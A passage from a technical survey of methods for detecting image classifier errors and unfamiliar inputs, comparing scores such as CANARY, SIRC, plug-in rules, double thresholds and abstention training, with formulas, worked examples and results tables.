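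The proof also replaces each score with the logarithm of its ratio, on the grounds that this preserves the score's ranking. This is true of a single score, but rescaling one of two scores can change the ranking by their sum. The reason to combine scores is therefore that it usually worked in the experiments.

### What the MSP already captures

Shin and Kim asked which information in the feature vector is not reflected in the MSP. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so its feature vector can change in 768 independent directions. For each image, the MSP rises fastest in one direction, and very small changes along the 767 directions perpendicular to it barely affect the MSP. This doesn't imply that those changes are related to errors.

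Shin and Kim tested this with a factorial experiment, which varies several design choices separately. Every score used the residual, the part of a feature vector left after removing the main patterns of variation. They varied how they found those patterns, how they measured distance, and whether they compared an image with all training images or only with those of its predicted class.

When each score was used alone on ViT-B/16, comparing with the predicted class changed the error AUROC most, by 5.6 points, while the method of finding the patterns changed it by 2.1 and the distance measure by 1.5. But when the scores were combined with the MSP, the advantage of comparing with the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. Shin and Kim infer that the MSP already contains most of the information in distances between classes, because the final layer uses the directions that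 separate the classes.

On ImageNet-A, comparing with the predicted class still improved on the MSP for every network. Comparing with all training images helped less, and on ViT-B/16 it made the combined score worse than the MSP. Another score that ignores the predicted class measures how badly a feature vector fits the main patterns in the whole dataset. Combining it with the MSP also lowered the average AUROC in six of eight tests.

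The best distance measure depended on the network. On ViT-B/16, the residuals of each class roughly follow a normal distribution, and a distance based on fitting a normal distribution to each class had an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.747 for the kNN distance. On ResNet-50, extreme residuals are more common, and the kNN distance had the higher AUROC, 0.722 compared with 0.703. Shin and Kim chose the kNN distance because it was the best or close to the best on all six networks.

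### How CANARY works

The method that Shin and Kim built from these findings, CANARY, adds a residual distance to the MSP without retraining the classifier:

1. **Remove the main patterns.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. CANARY usually removes the top 512, which leaves 256 dimensions on ViT-B/16.
2. **Measure distance within the predicted class.** It stores the residuals of the correctly classified training images by class. For a new image, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest residual in the class that the classifier predicted.
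3. **Convert both scores to percentiles.** The distance becomes $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther from their own neighbours than the new image does. The MSP becomes $s_m$, the share of those images with an MSP no higher than the new one.
4. **Combine them.** The final score is $w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$. The weight $w$ is the one that gives the best error AUROC on ordinary validation images.

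Suppose image A has $s_m = 0.50$ and $s_r = 0.10$, so its MSP is middling and its residual is unusual for its class. Image B has $s_m = 0.45$ and $s_r = 0.60$. With $w = 0.95$, the value for ViT-B/16, A ranks slightly above B, as it would by MSP alone. With $w = 0.70$, the value for EfficientNet-B4, B ranks well above A.

Removing the main patterns matters little once the score includes the MSP. On Swin-B, another transformer, the combined score's AUROC changed by less than 0.001 when CANARY removed 512 directions instead of none. Shin and Kim explain that combining the scores discards whatever the residual shares with the MSP. If so, a kNN distance within the predicted class would work about as well on the whole feature vector, and removing the patterns mainly reduces the data to store and search.

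### How large CANARY's gains are

Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifts: 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The table lists the networks from strongest to weakest MSP on ordinary validation images. The last two columns give the error AUROC averaged over the shifts.

| Network | MSP, ordinary images | MSP, shifted | CANARY, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
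| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

CANARY gains more where the MSP is weaker. This also held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with the stronger MSP gained 0.08 points of AUROC and the other gained 0.42. An operator can therefore use ordinary labelled images to predict roughly how much CANARY will help.

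AUGRC, the share of all inputs that end in an accepted error, averaged over thresholds, improved only slightly. It fell from 15.53% to 15.33% on EfficientNet-B4, or two fewer accepted errors per 1,000 inputs, and from 9.82% to 9.80% on ViT-B/16, or two fewer per 10,000. But CANARY adds little overhead. It needs about 0.6 gigabytes of stored data for ViT-B/16 and takes about 50 microseconds more per image.

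CANARY also rarely does worse than the MSP. It matched or beat the MSP on e-AURC in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and shift, and on AUROC in 379. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. These counts include improvements of any size, so they are better evidence that CANARY is safe to add than that it helps much. All but 10 of the combinations used artificially corrupted copies of the same validation images.

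The largest gains came on natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, EfficientNet-B4's AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. Even there, fDBD, an OOD detector based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, beat CANARY on all five networks. But fDBD did much worse than the MSP on most corruptions, so choosing it would require knowing which kind of shift to expect.

The 20 scores in the comparison do not include the margin. On some networks, MSP is weak only because it makes poor use of the logits, and the margin can fix this without any training data. Part of CANARY's gains on such networks may come from fixing the same problem. The delta scores did add information beyond the margin, which suggests that CANARY might too, but this needs a direct test.

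CANARY cannot detect an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, so a dog's features would lie close to those of correctly classified cats, and the dog could also have a high MSP. Shin and Kim point out that many ImageNet-A images have unusual residuals, and CANARY beat the MSP there on every network, but its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.71.

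### Averaging several predictions

Repeated predictions can come from an ensemble of separately trained networks, or from one network run several times with Monte Carlo dropout. A detector can average the outputs and compute a single MSP, or measure how much the outputs disagree. For OOD detection, *Don't Collapse Your Features* measures disagreement in an ensemble by summing the variances of the class probabilities. For dropout it uses mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the separate outputs.

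A detector based on disagreement between networks can miss errors that the averaged MSP would catch. Suppose that for one image, one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another network gives the reverse. For a second image, both networks give each class 0.5. The averaged MSP is 0.5 for both images, so a detector that used it would refuse both. The mutual information is 0.37 for the first image and 0 for the second, so a detector based on disagreement would accept the second, even though its prediction is a guess.

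Ensembles of separately trained networks did best in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, while dropout did not improve on the MSP in Geifman and El-Yaniv's. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested an ensemble that needs less compute, with five final layers sharing one set of features. Its averaged MSP had an error AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single final layer. The five layers probably make many of the same mistakes because they share features, so this result is weak evidence against full ensembles.

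One network can also average its predictions over altered copies of the same image. Kalita and Singh used mirrored copies and copies moved by two pixels. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC stayed at 0.865 on 13 networks with ImageNet features and a new final layer. Counting how often the copies received the same label gave a much lower AUROC of 0.742.

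### Checking whether a prediction survives small changes

It seems reasonable to distrust a prediction that changes when someone rotates the image by two degrees. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six mild changes: a small rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Label stability, $S$, is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same. Confidence deviation, $D$, is the average change in the MSP. Their consistency score is

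$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D).$$

On unshifted images, it ranked errors less well than the MSP in every family of networks:

| Networks | MSP | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ImageNet features | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, ImageNet features | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 from the start | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

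Adding label stability to a model that already used the MSP and the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.001. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, label stability detected errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508. Checking label stability also made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

Kalita and Singh explain the failure with a short inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the margin and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in the logits. Another class can overtake the predicted one only if the gap between their logits, which is at least $\gamma$, closes. The smallest change that does this lowers the top logit by $\gamma/2$ and raises the second by the same amount, so

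$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \ge \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

With a margin of 3, for instance, the prediction cannot flip unless the logits move by at least 2.12. Whether it flips therefore depends largely on the margin, which the original output already provides. Consistency can add information only if, among images with the same logits, small changes affect wrong predictions differently from correct ones. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no difference within groups, where the size of the logit movement separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515.

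A prediction can also be stable and wrong. In one set of retinal scans, drusen (deposits under the retina) appeared in 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. A ResNet-18 classifier recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its errors on them were as stable as its other errors.

Consistency does help when the original output is misleading. On images with added noise, where networks are badly overconfident, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring the image was the most useful single check, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise. But on images that were already blurred, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin.

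To benefit much from the consistency measures, an operator would need to know which corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine these measures with the usual confidence scores. The measures improved AUROC by 0.13 when the model was trained on labelled images with the same type of noise as the test images, but by 0.002 when it was trained only on other families of corruption.

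Adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to make a classifier err, also produce confident mistakes. On a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, the consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.87, versus 0.32 for the MSP. An attacker who knows about the check can look for pixel changes that also keep the prediction stable. In one test of this, the attacked images looked more stable than ordinary ones, but only 6% of the attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% when the attacker ignored the check.

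## Should errors and unfamiliar inputs be handled by one score or two?

The scores that best detect new classes are often poor at detecting errors on familiar ones. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes. They measured how well each score separated the model's correct predictions from its errors on those classes, and from images in nine collections of new classes. The table gives the AUROC for each comparison.

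| Score | Correct against misclassified ID images | Correct ID images against new classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 |

Energy and ViM were about one point better than the MSP on new classes but eight to ten points worse on ordinary errors. A designer who expects both problems can merge a softmax score and an OOD score into one number, or keep both and give each its own threshold.

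### SIRC: adjusting the MSP for unusual inputs

Xia and Bouganis merge the scores with a formula they call Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). With the MSP as the softmax score, it is

$$s_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = -\,(1 - s_{\text{MSP}})\left(1 + e^{-b\,(s_{\text{OOD}} - a)}\right).$$

The term $1 - s_{\text{MSP}}$ is the total probability that the network assigns to the classes it did not predict. The second bracket multiplies this probability by a factor that is close to 1 for ordinary inputs and grows exponentially as the OOD score falls (a lower score means a more unusual input).

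For the OOD score, Xia and Bouganis use either the sum of the absolute values of the features (the L1 norm) or the negative length of the residual, so higher values mean more familiar inputs. Neither score uses the predicted class, unlike the distance that CANARY combines with the MSP. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to the average OOD score on ID data minus three standard deviations, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation, so SIRC needs no examples of new classes.

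Four images show how the formula works with these settings:

| Image | MSP | OOD score | Factor | SIRC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | average | 1.05 | −0.105 |
| B | 0.80 | average | 1.05 | −0.210 |
| C | 0.97 | 5 standard deviations below average | 8.39 | −0.252 |
| D | 0.9999 | 5 standard deviations below average | 8.39 | −0.0008 |

A and B keep the order the MSP gives them. C has a higher MSP than either, but its features are so unusual that it drops below both. D is equally unusual but still ranks first, because its doubt is so small that it stays small when multiplied by 8. SIRC can therefore miss a new-class image if its MSP is close to 1.

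Simpler combinations affect ordinary images more. ViM adds its two components, so a given change in the out-of-distribution (OOD) component shifts the score equally for familiar and unfamiliar images. The GradNorm detector multiplies its components, so adding a constant to one of them would change the ranking.

SIRC found ordinary errors almost as well as the MSP, losing less than 0.2 points of AUROC. On new classes, the average AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.926 with the residual and to 0.915 with the L1 norm. The gains varied widely. With the residual, the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.982 on images of random noise but stayed at about 0.855 on new classes chosen to resemble the training classes.

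A bad OOD score barely reduced SIRC's performance. On iNaturalist images of plants and animals, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.401, worse than guessing, but SIRC scored 0.941, close to the MSP's 0.942. The residual made those images look familiar, so the factor stayed near 1 and the MSP determined the ranking.

### Why SIRC fails on CLIP

SIRC with the L1 norm did much worse when Heng and Soh applied it to CLIP. On ordinary ImageNet images, its AURC (multiplied by 100) was 16.3, compared with 9.08 for the MSP. Its NAURC was 1.04, slightly worse than a random ranking.

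The likely cause is the scale of CLIP's softmax output. Heng and Soh compute the MSP for CLIP with MCM, which applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the class descriptions. These similarities differ little from class to class, so unless something magnifies the differences, the softmax spreads its probability almost evenly over the 1,000 classes, and every image has an MSP near 0.001.

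SIRC then ranks images almost entirely by the feature norm. For images with an MSP of 0.001 and 0.002, the doubt term (1 − MSP) is 0.999 and 0.998, a difference of 0.1%. Lowering the feature norm from its average by one standard deviation raises the factor that multiplies this term by 8%, from 1.05 to 1.14. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, the feature norm separated right from wrong predictions no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.481.

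Heng and Soh's other results fit this explanation. When the softmax is nearly flat, as it is on CLIP, the MSP should rank images almost exactly as the maximum logit does, and both had an AURC of 9.08 on ordinary ImageNet images. On EVA, whose softmax is not flat, the MSP had an AURC of 3.32 and the maximum logit 4.53, while SIRC was only slightly worse than the MSP, at 3.68. On product reviews, SIRC and the MSP nearly tied, at 12.3 and 12.2.

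In Heng and Soh's experiment with ResNet-50, SIRC raised the AURC on ordinary images from 9.67 to 18.9. A flat softmax does not explain this increase, and Xia and Bouganis had earlier found almost no loss in performance with the same type of network. Heng and Soh's experiment may contain a mistake. In their results on new classes, SIRC has exactly the same AURC for CLIP as for EVA on all four collections, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

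Under covariate shift, SIRC can also lower the scores of correct predictions. It treats unusual features as a sign of a new class, but a sketch or a blurred photograph may have unusual features and still get the right label.

### The optimal way to combine error and novelty

SIRC's formula is based on how the scores are distributed. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, instead derive the best rule for accepting inputs from the penalty for each kind of mistake.

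Let the penalty be $c_{\text{in}}$ for refusing an in-distribution (ID) input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting a new-class input, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting an ID input that the classifier gets wrong. These penalties also reflect how common new classes are. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the best available answer is wrong if $x$ is ID, and let the density ratio $\rho(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of $x$ among new-class inputs divided by its density among ID inputs.

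Refusing $x$ has an expected cost proportional to $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Accepting it costs $(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,e(x)$ for the possible misclassification, plus $c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the possible new class. Dividing everything by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the optimal rule, which is to refuse when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,e(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,\rho(x) > c_{\text{in}}.$$

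Suppose $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, which leaves 0.5 for ID errors. An image with a 10% chance of error and a density ratio of 0.1 scores 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so the system accepts it. An image with a 1% chance of error and a ratio of 1 scores 0.005 + 0.3 = 0.305, so the system rejects it, even though the classifier would almost certainly be right if the image were ID.

If $c_{\text{out}}$ is 0, the rule reduces to a version of Chow's rule. If ID errors carry no penalty, it becomes a pure OOD detector that thresholds the density ratio. If every accepted mistake carries the same penalty, it rejects the inputs least likely to be classified correctly, counting any input from a new class as an error. One score is therefore enough in theory, but computing it requires both the error probability and the density ratio.

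The MSP can be badly misleading because it lacks the density ratio. Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs also receives images of foxes. One image has a 9% chance of showing a cat, 1% a dog and 90% a fox. The classifier divides all the probability between cat and dog, so even if perfectly trained it reports 90% for "cat". Another image has a 60% chance of showing a cat and 40% a dog, so the classifier reports 60%. The MSP ranks the probable fox higher, although "cat" is right for only 9% of such images. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind no threshold on the MSP reproduces the optimal decisions.

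The optimal rule adds its two terms, while SIRC multiplies them, so Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general. Image D shows the difference, because under the additive rule a high enough density ratio leads to a refusal no matter how certain the classifier is.

### Estimating the two terms

Neither $e(x)$ nor $\rho(x)$ is known, so the plug-in rule from Narasimhan and colleagues uses estimates of both. They offer two ways to get these estimates.

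The black-box version uses only ID data. It takes the MSP as the probability of being right and treats an existing OOD score as an estimate of $1/\rho$. The system refuses an input when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,s_{\text{MSP}} - \frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{OOD}}} < 1 - 2c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}.$$

This matches the optimal rule if both estimates are exact, and Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the extra loss is small when the estimates are nearly right. But the L1 norm and the residual are not density ratios. Multiplying every feature norm by 100 would leave the OOD ranking unchanged but nearly remove the novelty term from the rule.

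The loss-based version learns the ratio from examples. It requires a "wild" set of unlabelled inputs that mixes ID and new-class inputs, such as those the system receives in use. The network learns the ordinary classification task and, through an extra output, to tell the ID training set from the wild set.

This output estimates how common an input is in the wild set relative to the ID data. It must be corrected because the wild set also contains ID inputs. For inputs that are certainly ID, the relative frequency equals the share of ID data in the wild set, because new classes contribute nothing to it. If it averages 0.1 for these inputs, ID data make up a tenth of the wild set. An input with a relative frequency of 0.55 then has a density ratio of (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.5.

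### How the plug-in rule compares with SIRC

Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods on equal numbers of ID and new-class images, weighting an accepted new-class image three times as heavily as an accepted ID error. The table shows the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve for four of their tests. Lower values are better. Because of the weighting, they can't be compared with ordinary AURC values.

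| Test | MSP | SIRC, L1 norm | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, L1 norm | Plug-in, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 0.318 | 0.295 | 0.270 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-100 with textures | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.355 | 0.241 | 0.461 |
| ImageNet with faces | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.178 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet with textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.270 | 0.252 |

The black-box plug-in rule had larger gains and larger losses than SIRC. With the L1 norm, it beat the MSP in every CIFAR-100 test and lost to it in all eight ImageNet tests. With the residual, it was the best method in five of the eight ImageNet tests but clearly worse than the MSP in the other three. SIRC with the L1 norm never differed from the MSP by more than 0.012 on ImageNet. SIRC's form limits the harm from a bad OOD score, whereas in the plug-in rule that score can change the ranking of every input.

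The loss-based version had the lowest cost in five of seven CIFAR-100 tests when the wild set contained the same new classes as the test. When the wild set came from other images, it was best in only three of ten tests, and the black-box rule, which is built without examples of new classes, was best in the other seven. Learning the density ratio helps if the designer can sample the new classes that will arrive, and is less reliable otherwise.

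### Double scoring: one threshold for each problem

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, keep the scores separate. Their system accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}.$$

If the error probability and density ratio were known, setting a separate threshold on each would be worse than combining them. With the penalties from the earlier example, the optimal rule accepts an image with a 30% chance of error and a ratio of 0.1, and another with a 5% chance and a ratio of 0.55, but refuses one with a 30% chance and a ratio of 0.55. Any pair of thresholds that accepts the first two images must also accept the third, because it has the same chance of error as the first and the same ratio as the second.

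The practical advantage of two thresholds is that they use only the order of the inputs within each score, so the scores do not have to be probabilities or share a scale. This would avoid the CLIP problem with SIRC, and the arbitrary size of the feature norm in the plug-in rule would not matter.

Li and colleagues propose two metrics for such a system. Let TA be the number of accepted ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly, $N_{\text{acc}}$ the number of accepted inputs of any kind and $N_{\text{ID}}$ the number of ID inputs, accepted or not. Precision $P$ and recall $Q$ are

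$$P = \frac{\text{TA}}{N_{\text{acc}}}, \qquad Q = \frac{\text{TA}}{N_{\text{ID}}}.$$

DS-F1 is the highest value of the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, that any pair of thresholds reaches on the test data:

$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

Suppose there are 100 ID and 100 new-class images, and one pair of thresholds accepts 60 correct predictions, 5 ID errors and 15 new-class images. Precision is 60/80, recall is 60/100 and F1 is 0.667. Recall's denominator includes the classifier's errors, so F1 stays below 1 even if the scores perfectly separate correct predictions from everything else. The CIFAR-100 network in these experiments has 77.32% accuracy, so its F1 can be at most 0.872.

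DS-AURC extends AURC to two thresholds. Here coverage means the share of ID inputs that the system accepts, whereas the usual definition counts all inputs. Selective risk is still the error rate among everything accepted, with each new-class input counted as an error. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage $u$, and DS-AURC uses the one with the lowest risk:

$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min_{\text{pairs with coverage } u} R(\tau_{\text{OOD}}, \tau_{\text{ID}})\, du$$

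### What the second threshold adds

Li and colleagues used the MSP as the ID score and paired it with 18 post-hoc alternatives. They did this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and on DeiT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, with DS-AURC in the last two columns.

| Test | MSP alone | Best single score | MSP in both roles | Best pair with the MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
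| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 202.6 | 198.5 (SIRC) | 202.4 | 196.5 (SIRC) |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 368.1 | 336.0 (ReAct) | 367.6 | 313.1 (Gram) |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 241.4 | 241.4 (MSP) | 241.4 | 226.2 (Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 98.2 | 93.0 (KLM) | 98.1 | 77.3 (Mahalanobis) |

The best pair of scores lowered AURC by 3% and 6% on near-OOD classes and by 15% and 21% on far-OOD classes, compared with using the MSP in both roles. Against the best single score, a stronger baseline, the improvement on CIFAR-100 fell to 1% for near-OOD and 7% for far-OOD classes.

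A score that performs very poorly on its own can still work well in combination with the MSP. Gram, which detects unusual correlations among a network's internal features, had an AURC of 548.6 by itself on the far-OOD test for CIFAR-100, but it was still the best score to combine with the MSP there. With two thresholds, the system can use Gram to remove only the strangest inputs and use the MSP for the rest.

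DS-F1 improved much less. On the near-OOD tests, the best pair raised it from 67.42% to 67.67% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.55% to 70.70% on ImageNet. On the far-OOD tests, the gains were 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points on ImageNet. For 11 of the 18 partners on ImageNet, DS-F1 equaled the MSP's in both tests, which suggests that the best OOD threshold often rejected almost no inputs.

The single scores also included SIRC and the plug-in rule. On CIFAR-100, SIRC lowered the MSP's AURC by about 2% on near-OOD classes and up to 5% on far-OOD ones, but on ImageNet it raised AURC. The plug-in rule with the L1 norm was within 0.03 of the MSP on both CIFAR-100 tests, whereas Narasimhan and colleagues had reported large gains. The rule's novelty term may be too small to affect the ranking, since the reciprocal of a large feature norm is close to zero. The two studies also weigh errors differently.

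The AURC on far-OOD classes for CIFAR-100 is probably high because the mixture with house numbers has more new-class images, as in the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. The far-OOD images were about as easy to detect as the near-OOD ones, since the MSP separated them from ID images with AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.808, respectively.

### Why two thresholds cannot score worse than one

Li and colleagues prove that double scoring never does worse than one of its scores alone. Setting the OOD threshold low enough to accept every input leaves a system that uses only the ID score. The search over pairs of thresholds therefore includes the single-score system, so its best result is at least as good.

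The proof does not show whether an operator could find the best pair of thresholds. DS-AURC uses the test labels to choose a pair for each level of coverage. Using the MSP in both roles adds no information, yet it lowers AURC on CIFAR-100 from 202.6 to 202.4. The drop is small, but a search over two different scores has far more ways to fit the test data. The guarantee also does not cover combinations such as SIRC, which can accept sets of inputs that no pair of thresholds can.

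One of the paper's results contradicts the guarantee. The accept rule treats the two scores symmetrically, so swapping them should change nothing. But on the near-OOD test for CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report a DS-AURC of 198 with ViM as the OOD score and the MSP as the ID score, and 673 with the roles reversed. The MSP alone has an AURC of 202.6, and by the definition no pair that includes it should do worse. Li and colleagues conclude that ViM is a poor ID score, but the 673 probably comes from the software, perhaps from a range of thresholds that does not suit ViM's values, and is not evidence about which score should fill which role.

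### Choosing thresholds before the new classes arrive

It is more realistic to choose the thresholds on one set of new classes and test them on another. Li and colleagues did this with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the MSP as the ID score and ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values, as the OOD score. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as the new classes, then tested them on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The table gives F1 in per cent.

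| Accept rule | Validation, CIFAR-10 | Test on MNIST, thresholds from validation | Test on MNIST, thresholds tuned on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second threshold still helped after the transfer, but only by 1.1 points over ReAct alone. The wrong thresholds lowered the pair's performance by 5.9 points. Either score alone, with a threshold tuned on the test set, would have beaten the transferred pair.

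The best MSP threshold for the pair fell from 0.927 on the validation data to 0.371 on the test data. ReAct was probably removing many of the digits by itself, so a strict MSP threshold mostly rejected correct predictions. An operator who does not know which new classes will arrive cannot predict such a change. The 1.1 points also come from a single experiment with one pair of scores and one change of new classes, so they may not hold elsewhere.

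The main comparison has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues chose the settings of the post-hoc detectors using both ID and OOD validation images. The MSP has no settings, so only its competitors benefited from the OOD images. In use, a designer might have no OOD examples, or only ones that differ from the inputs the classifier later receives. The paper's training method, SURE+, changes the classifier but does not specify how to choose the thresholds.

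Both metrics also count every accepted OOD input as a failure, whatever label the classifier gives it. That is right for new classes, but under covariate shift it would penalise a system for accepting a sketch that it classified correctly. An operator who wants to accept such predictions would have to change the metric to count them as correct, and would also need an OOD score that rejects new classes but not familiar classes in an unfamiliar style.

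## Can training make errors easier to detect?

All the scores so far apply to a fixed, already trained classifier. A designer who can retrain the classifier can add an output trained to signal when to abstain, or change the ordinary training so that an existing score, such as the MSP, ranks errors below correct predictions more reliably. Research has shifted from mostly adding outputs to mostly changing the training.

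### Networks that learn when to abstain

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) point out in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the MSP can be high even for errors, because it is always the largest probability. They prefer the probability the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 for a picture of a dog, the MSP is 0.7 but the true-class probability is 0.3. A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is right, because no other class can have more, and one below $1/K$ guarantees that it is wrong.

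The true class is unknown when the system is in use, so a second network, ConfidNet, learns to use the classifier's features to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. It trains on the same labelled images as the classifier, with a squared-error loss, while the classifier stays fixed.

Much of the target's power comes from the label, which ConfidNet cannot see. The best guess under squared error is the average true-class probability for images like this one:

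$$\sum_{k} P(y = k \mid x)\, p_k$$

If the softmax probabilities are exactly right, this equals $\sum_k p_k^2$, which DOCTOR computes without training. ConfidNet can therefore add information only where the softmax probabilities are wrong and this can be detected from the features.

The measured gains were small. ConfidNet raised the error AUROC from the MSP's 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.921 and 0.861.

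One obstacle is a shortage of errors to learn from. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead, but the results were worse in five of six tests. This is probably because such a small set also contains few errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, train the classifier and the accept rule together. They compare this to an exam in which students answer five of ten questions, where a student may do better by studying only five topics. SelectiveNet has one output for the class and another, $g(x)$, between 0 and 1, for whether to accept. For a target coverage $c$, it minimises

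$$\hat R(f,g) + \lambda \max(0,\; c - \hat\phi)^2,$$

where $\hat R$ is the selective loss on the training data and $\hat\phi$ is the average of $g$. The second term penalises the network for accepting too little. A third output has to classify every training image, because otherwise the network would concentrate on part of the data before it had learned useful features.

On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.86%, against 1.05% for the MSP of an ordinary network. For 10,000 images, that is about 69 accepted errors instead of 84. Its main drawback is that each target coverage requires a separate network. Coverage on new images can also differ from the target, but unlabelled images are enough to correct the threshold.

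Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoid training one network per coverage. They treat classification as a bet. The network divides its stake among the $K$ classes and a reserve, $p_{K+1}$, and a bet on the right class pays $o$ times the amount placed on it. Training maximises the average of

$$\log\left(o\,p_y + p_{K+1}\right).$$

The best strategy never bets when $o$ is below 1 and never reserves anything when $o$ is above $K$, so $o$ has to lie between 1 and $K$. Suppose $o = 2$ and the most likely class has a 90% chance of being right. The best strategy then bets 80% on that class and reserves 20%. At a 60% chance it reserves 80%, and at 50% or less it reserves everything. The system abstains when the reserve is above a threshold. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives another rule, which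 accepts when $o$ times the largest bet exceeds the reserve. In this example, the rule accepts when the most likely class has a chance above two thirds.

With $o = 2$, the ideal reserve is twice the chance of being wrong, so it ranks images in the same order as Chow's rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one can compute the ideal reserve from the class probabilities without training a network for it, but they argue that the benefit comes from the features the network learns under this loss.

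Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, took networks trained to abstain but ranked their predictions by the ordinary class scores instead of the abstention outputs. This improved the results, which suggests that the training methods had helped mainly by producing better classifiers.

### Training the ranking directly

The correctness ranking loss, from *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), uses a count of how often the network has classified each training image correctly so far. It penalises a pair of images when the one with the lower count gets the higher confidence, and it needs no extra output. The counts ease the shortage of training errors, because an image that the network now classifies correctly may have been misclassified many times earlier in training.

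*TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) compares this loss with methods designed for OOD detection. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-100 networks on mildly corrupted images. The last column shows how well the MSP separates the corrupted images from images of new classes.

| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images | Error AUROC | New-class AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
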